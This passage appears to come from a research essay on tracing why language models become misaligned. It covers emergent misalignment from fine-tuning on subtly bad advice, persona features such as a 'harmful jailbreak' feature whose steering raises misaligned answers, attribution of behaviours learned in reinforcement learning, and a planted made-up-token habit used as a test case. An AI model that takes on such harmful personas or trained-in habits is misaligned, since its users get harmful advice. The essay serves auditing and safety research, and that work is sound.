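Fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen a harmful persona that the model acquired in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such personas in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice. Then they used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active in the misaligned version. These included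 features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation.

One study tested whether features affect behaviour by adding each feature's direction to the activations of a model trained on good advice. In the largest model, strengthening one "harmful jailbreak" feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment in this way, while random features almost never did.

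They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated 23 of these features. The pages came from Olmo 3's pretraining data because the models' developers haven't published theirs. The top pages included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking political opinion. The ranking shows what kind of text activates a feature, but not that such text created it.

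Vetter and colleagues tested the pages by fine-tuning models on them. When the human-written pages were reformatted as answers to prompts, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, from a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts and answers based on the same pages, the misalignment rate reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Similar synthetic data based on random pages gave 4.0% with the same model and learning rate. Both the subject of the pages and the way they were presented therefore affected the misalignment rate.

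This doesn't rule out the human-written pages as a cause. Fine-tuning on them tests whether more text of this kind is enough to cause misalignment in a model that has probably already been trained on a lot of it. The text could have been essential for forming the persona in pretraining, even if fine-tuning on more of it has little effect.

For this question, v(S) should be the behaviour of a model pretrained on the subset S and then put through the same fine-tuning. This value is well defined, but outsiders don't have the full pretraining data D, and a developer could afford to measure it for only a few subsets. A more practical test is to pretrain a smaller model with one large group of texts changed, keeping the later stages the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does this for text about AI. Adding more text about well-behaved AIs improved alignment, and the effect of the pretraining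 data persisted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. An auditor could test stories about villains in the same way.

### Rollouts that depend on earlier rollouts

In reinforcement learning, v(S) becomes ambiguous if the players are rollouts. Suppose a model uses a catchphrase in 10% of its answers, and training on one rewarded answer that contains it raises this rate by 10 percentage points. Training on one such answer brings the rate to 20%. The model then samples ten new answers, two of which contain the catchphrase, and training on those two brings the rate to 40%.

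An auditor could measure the effect of the original answer in two ways:

- Remove it but keep the ten recorded answers. The rate ends at 30%, so the effect is 10 points.
- Remove it and let the model sample ten answers again. Only one of them contains the catchphrase on average, so the rate ends at about 20% and the effect is about 20 points.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, calls the calculation with recorded data "replay" and proves that the effect it gives can have the opposite sign to the effect with new samples. In general, an auditor can't work out the effect with new samples from recorded data, even if they know how the model would respond to every possible sequence of later data. They would also need to know how a change in the model alters the data it later collects.

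The calculation is possible when the model affects later data only through its own choices and the auditor knows the probabilities of those choices. The auditor can then give more weight to recorded sequences that the altered model would have been more likely to produce. Training on fixed prompts with a fixed verifier seems to meet these conditions, but the weights are likely to be very unstable over thousands of long answers.

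Replay may be good enough when each update is small. Rege shows that, under certain conditions, the difference between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate. *RL-IF* tested this on two simulated robots by removing groups of samples and letting the altered model collect new data. Its attribution scores predicted the results about equally well with and without a term for the change in later samples, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.192 and 0.191 for one robot and 0.218 in both cases for the other. These scores are low, and the test covered only two rounds of updates. A behaviour that reinforces itself over hundreds of rounds might depend much more on resampling.

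A simpler solution is to choose players that the developer controls, such as prompts, reward signals or earlier fine-tuning data. For any subset S of these, the developer can run the training, let the model generate its own rollouts and average the result over seeds, which makes v(S) well defined again. This would have let OpenAI measure the effect of the reward behind the goblins, for example, but not determine which goblin mattered most.

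### False signals in BehaviorTrace

Even when the cause is known, scores for individual rollouts can be misleading. Nautiyal released BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for attribution in reinforcement learning, and used it on the planted habit of replying with a made-up token. The correct answer was the early rollouts that had received a bonus for the token.

Nautiyal first used one gradient for each training step, so all the rollouts in a step got the same score. When steps were ranked by how well their gradients matched the habit, about 40% of the flagged rollouts had received the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance. Ranking the steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the habit, worked just as well.

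This happened because a group of answers that all receive the same reward does not change the model. The planted bonus created differences in reward, so steps that contained it tended to have larger gradients. Among early steps that had changed the model, every method performed close to chance.

Nautiyal then scored rollouts separately, using new answers from a saved version of the model because the training logs had not kept the text. By this point, more than 80% of answers contained the made-up token. The model's probability for an answer predicted whether it contained the token at least as well as any gradient method did. The next table shows how often each method ranked an answer with the token above one without it, after adjusting for this probability; guessing would give 0.50.

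| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The better method changed from seed to seed. When Nautiyal sampled a new set of answers from the same seed 1 model, the figure for gradient direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from guessing. An auditor with one model and one set of answers could have confidently reported either result.

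Scoring individual tokens was more promising. The gradient for the made-up token had a cosine between 0.11 and 0.30 with a target taken from real answers that contained the token, on all three seeds. The cosines were near zero or negative when the target came from an artificial reply that began with the token. The other tokens in a whole answer seem to mask this signal. Scoring individual tokens may not help with a trait such as sycophancy, which isn't tied to a particular token.

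The study used a small model and one planted token, so other behaviours may be easier or harder to trace. But its controls require little extra work. An auditor should check that an attribution method does better than gradient size and answer probability, and repeat the test with new samples and several seeds. If the method passes, the auditor still needs to retrain the model without the suspected reward or prompts to find out whether the behaviour goes away.
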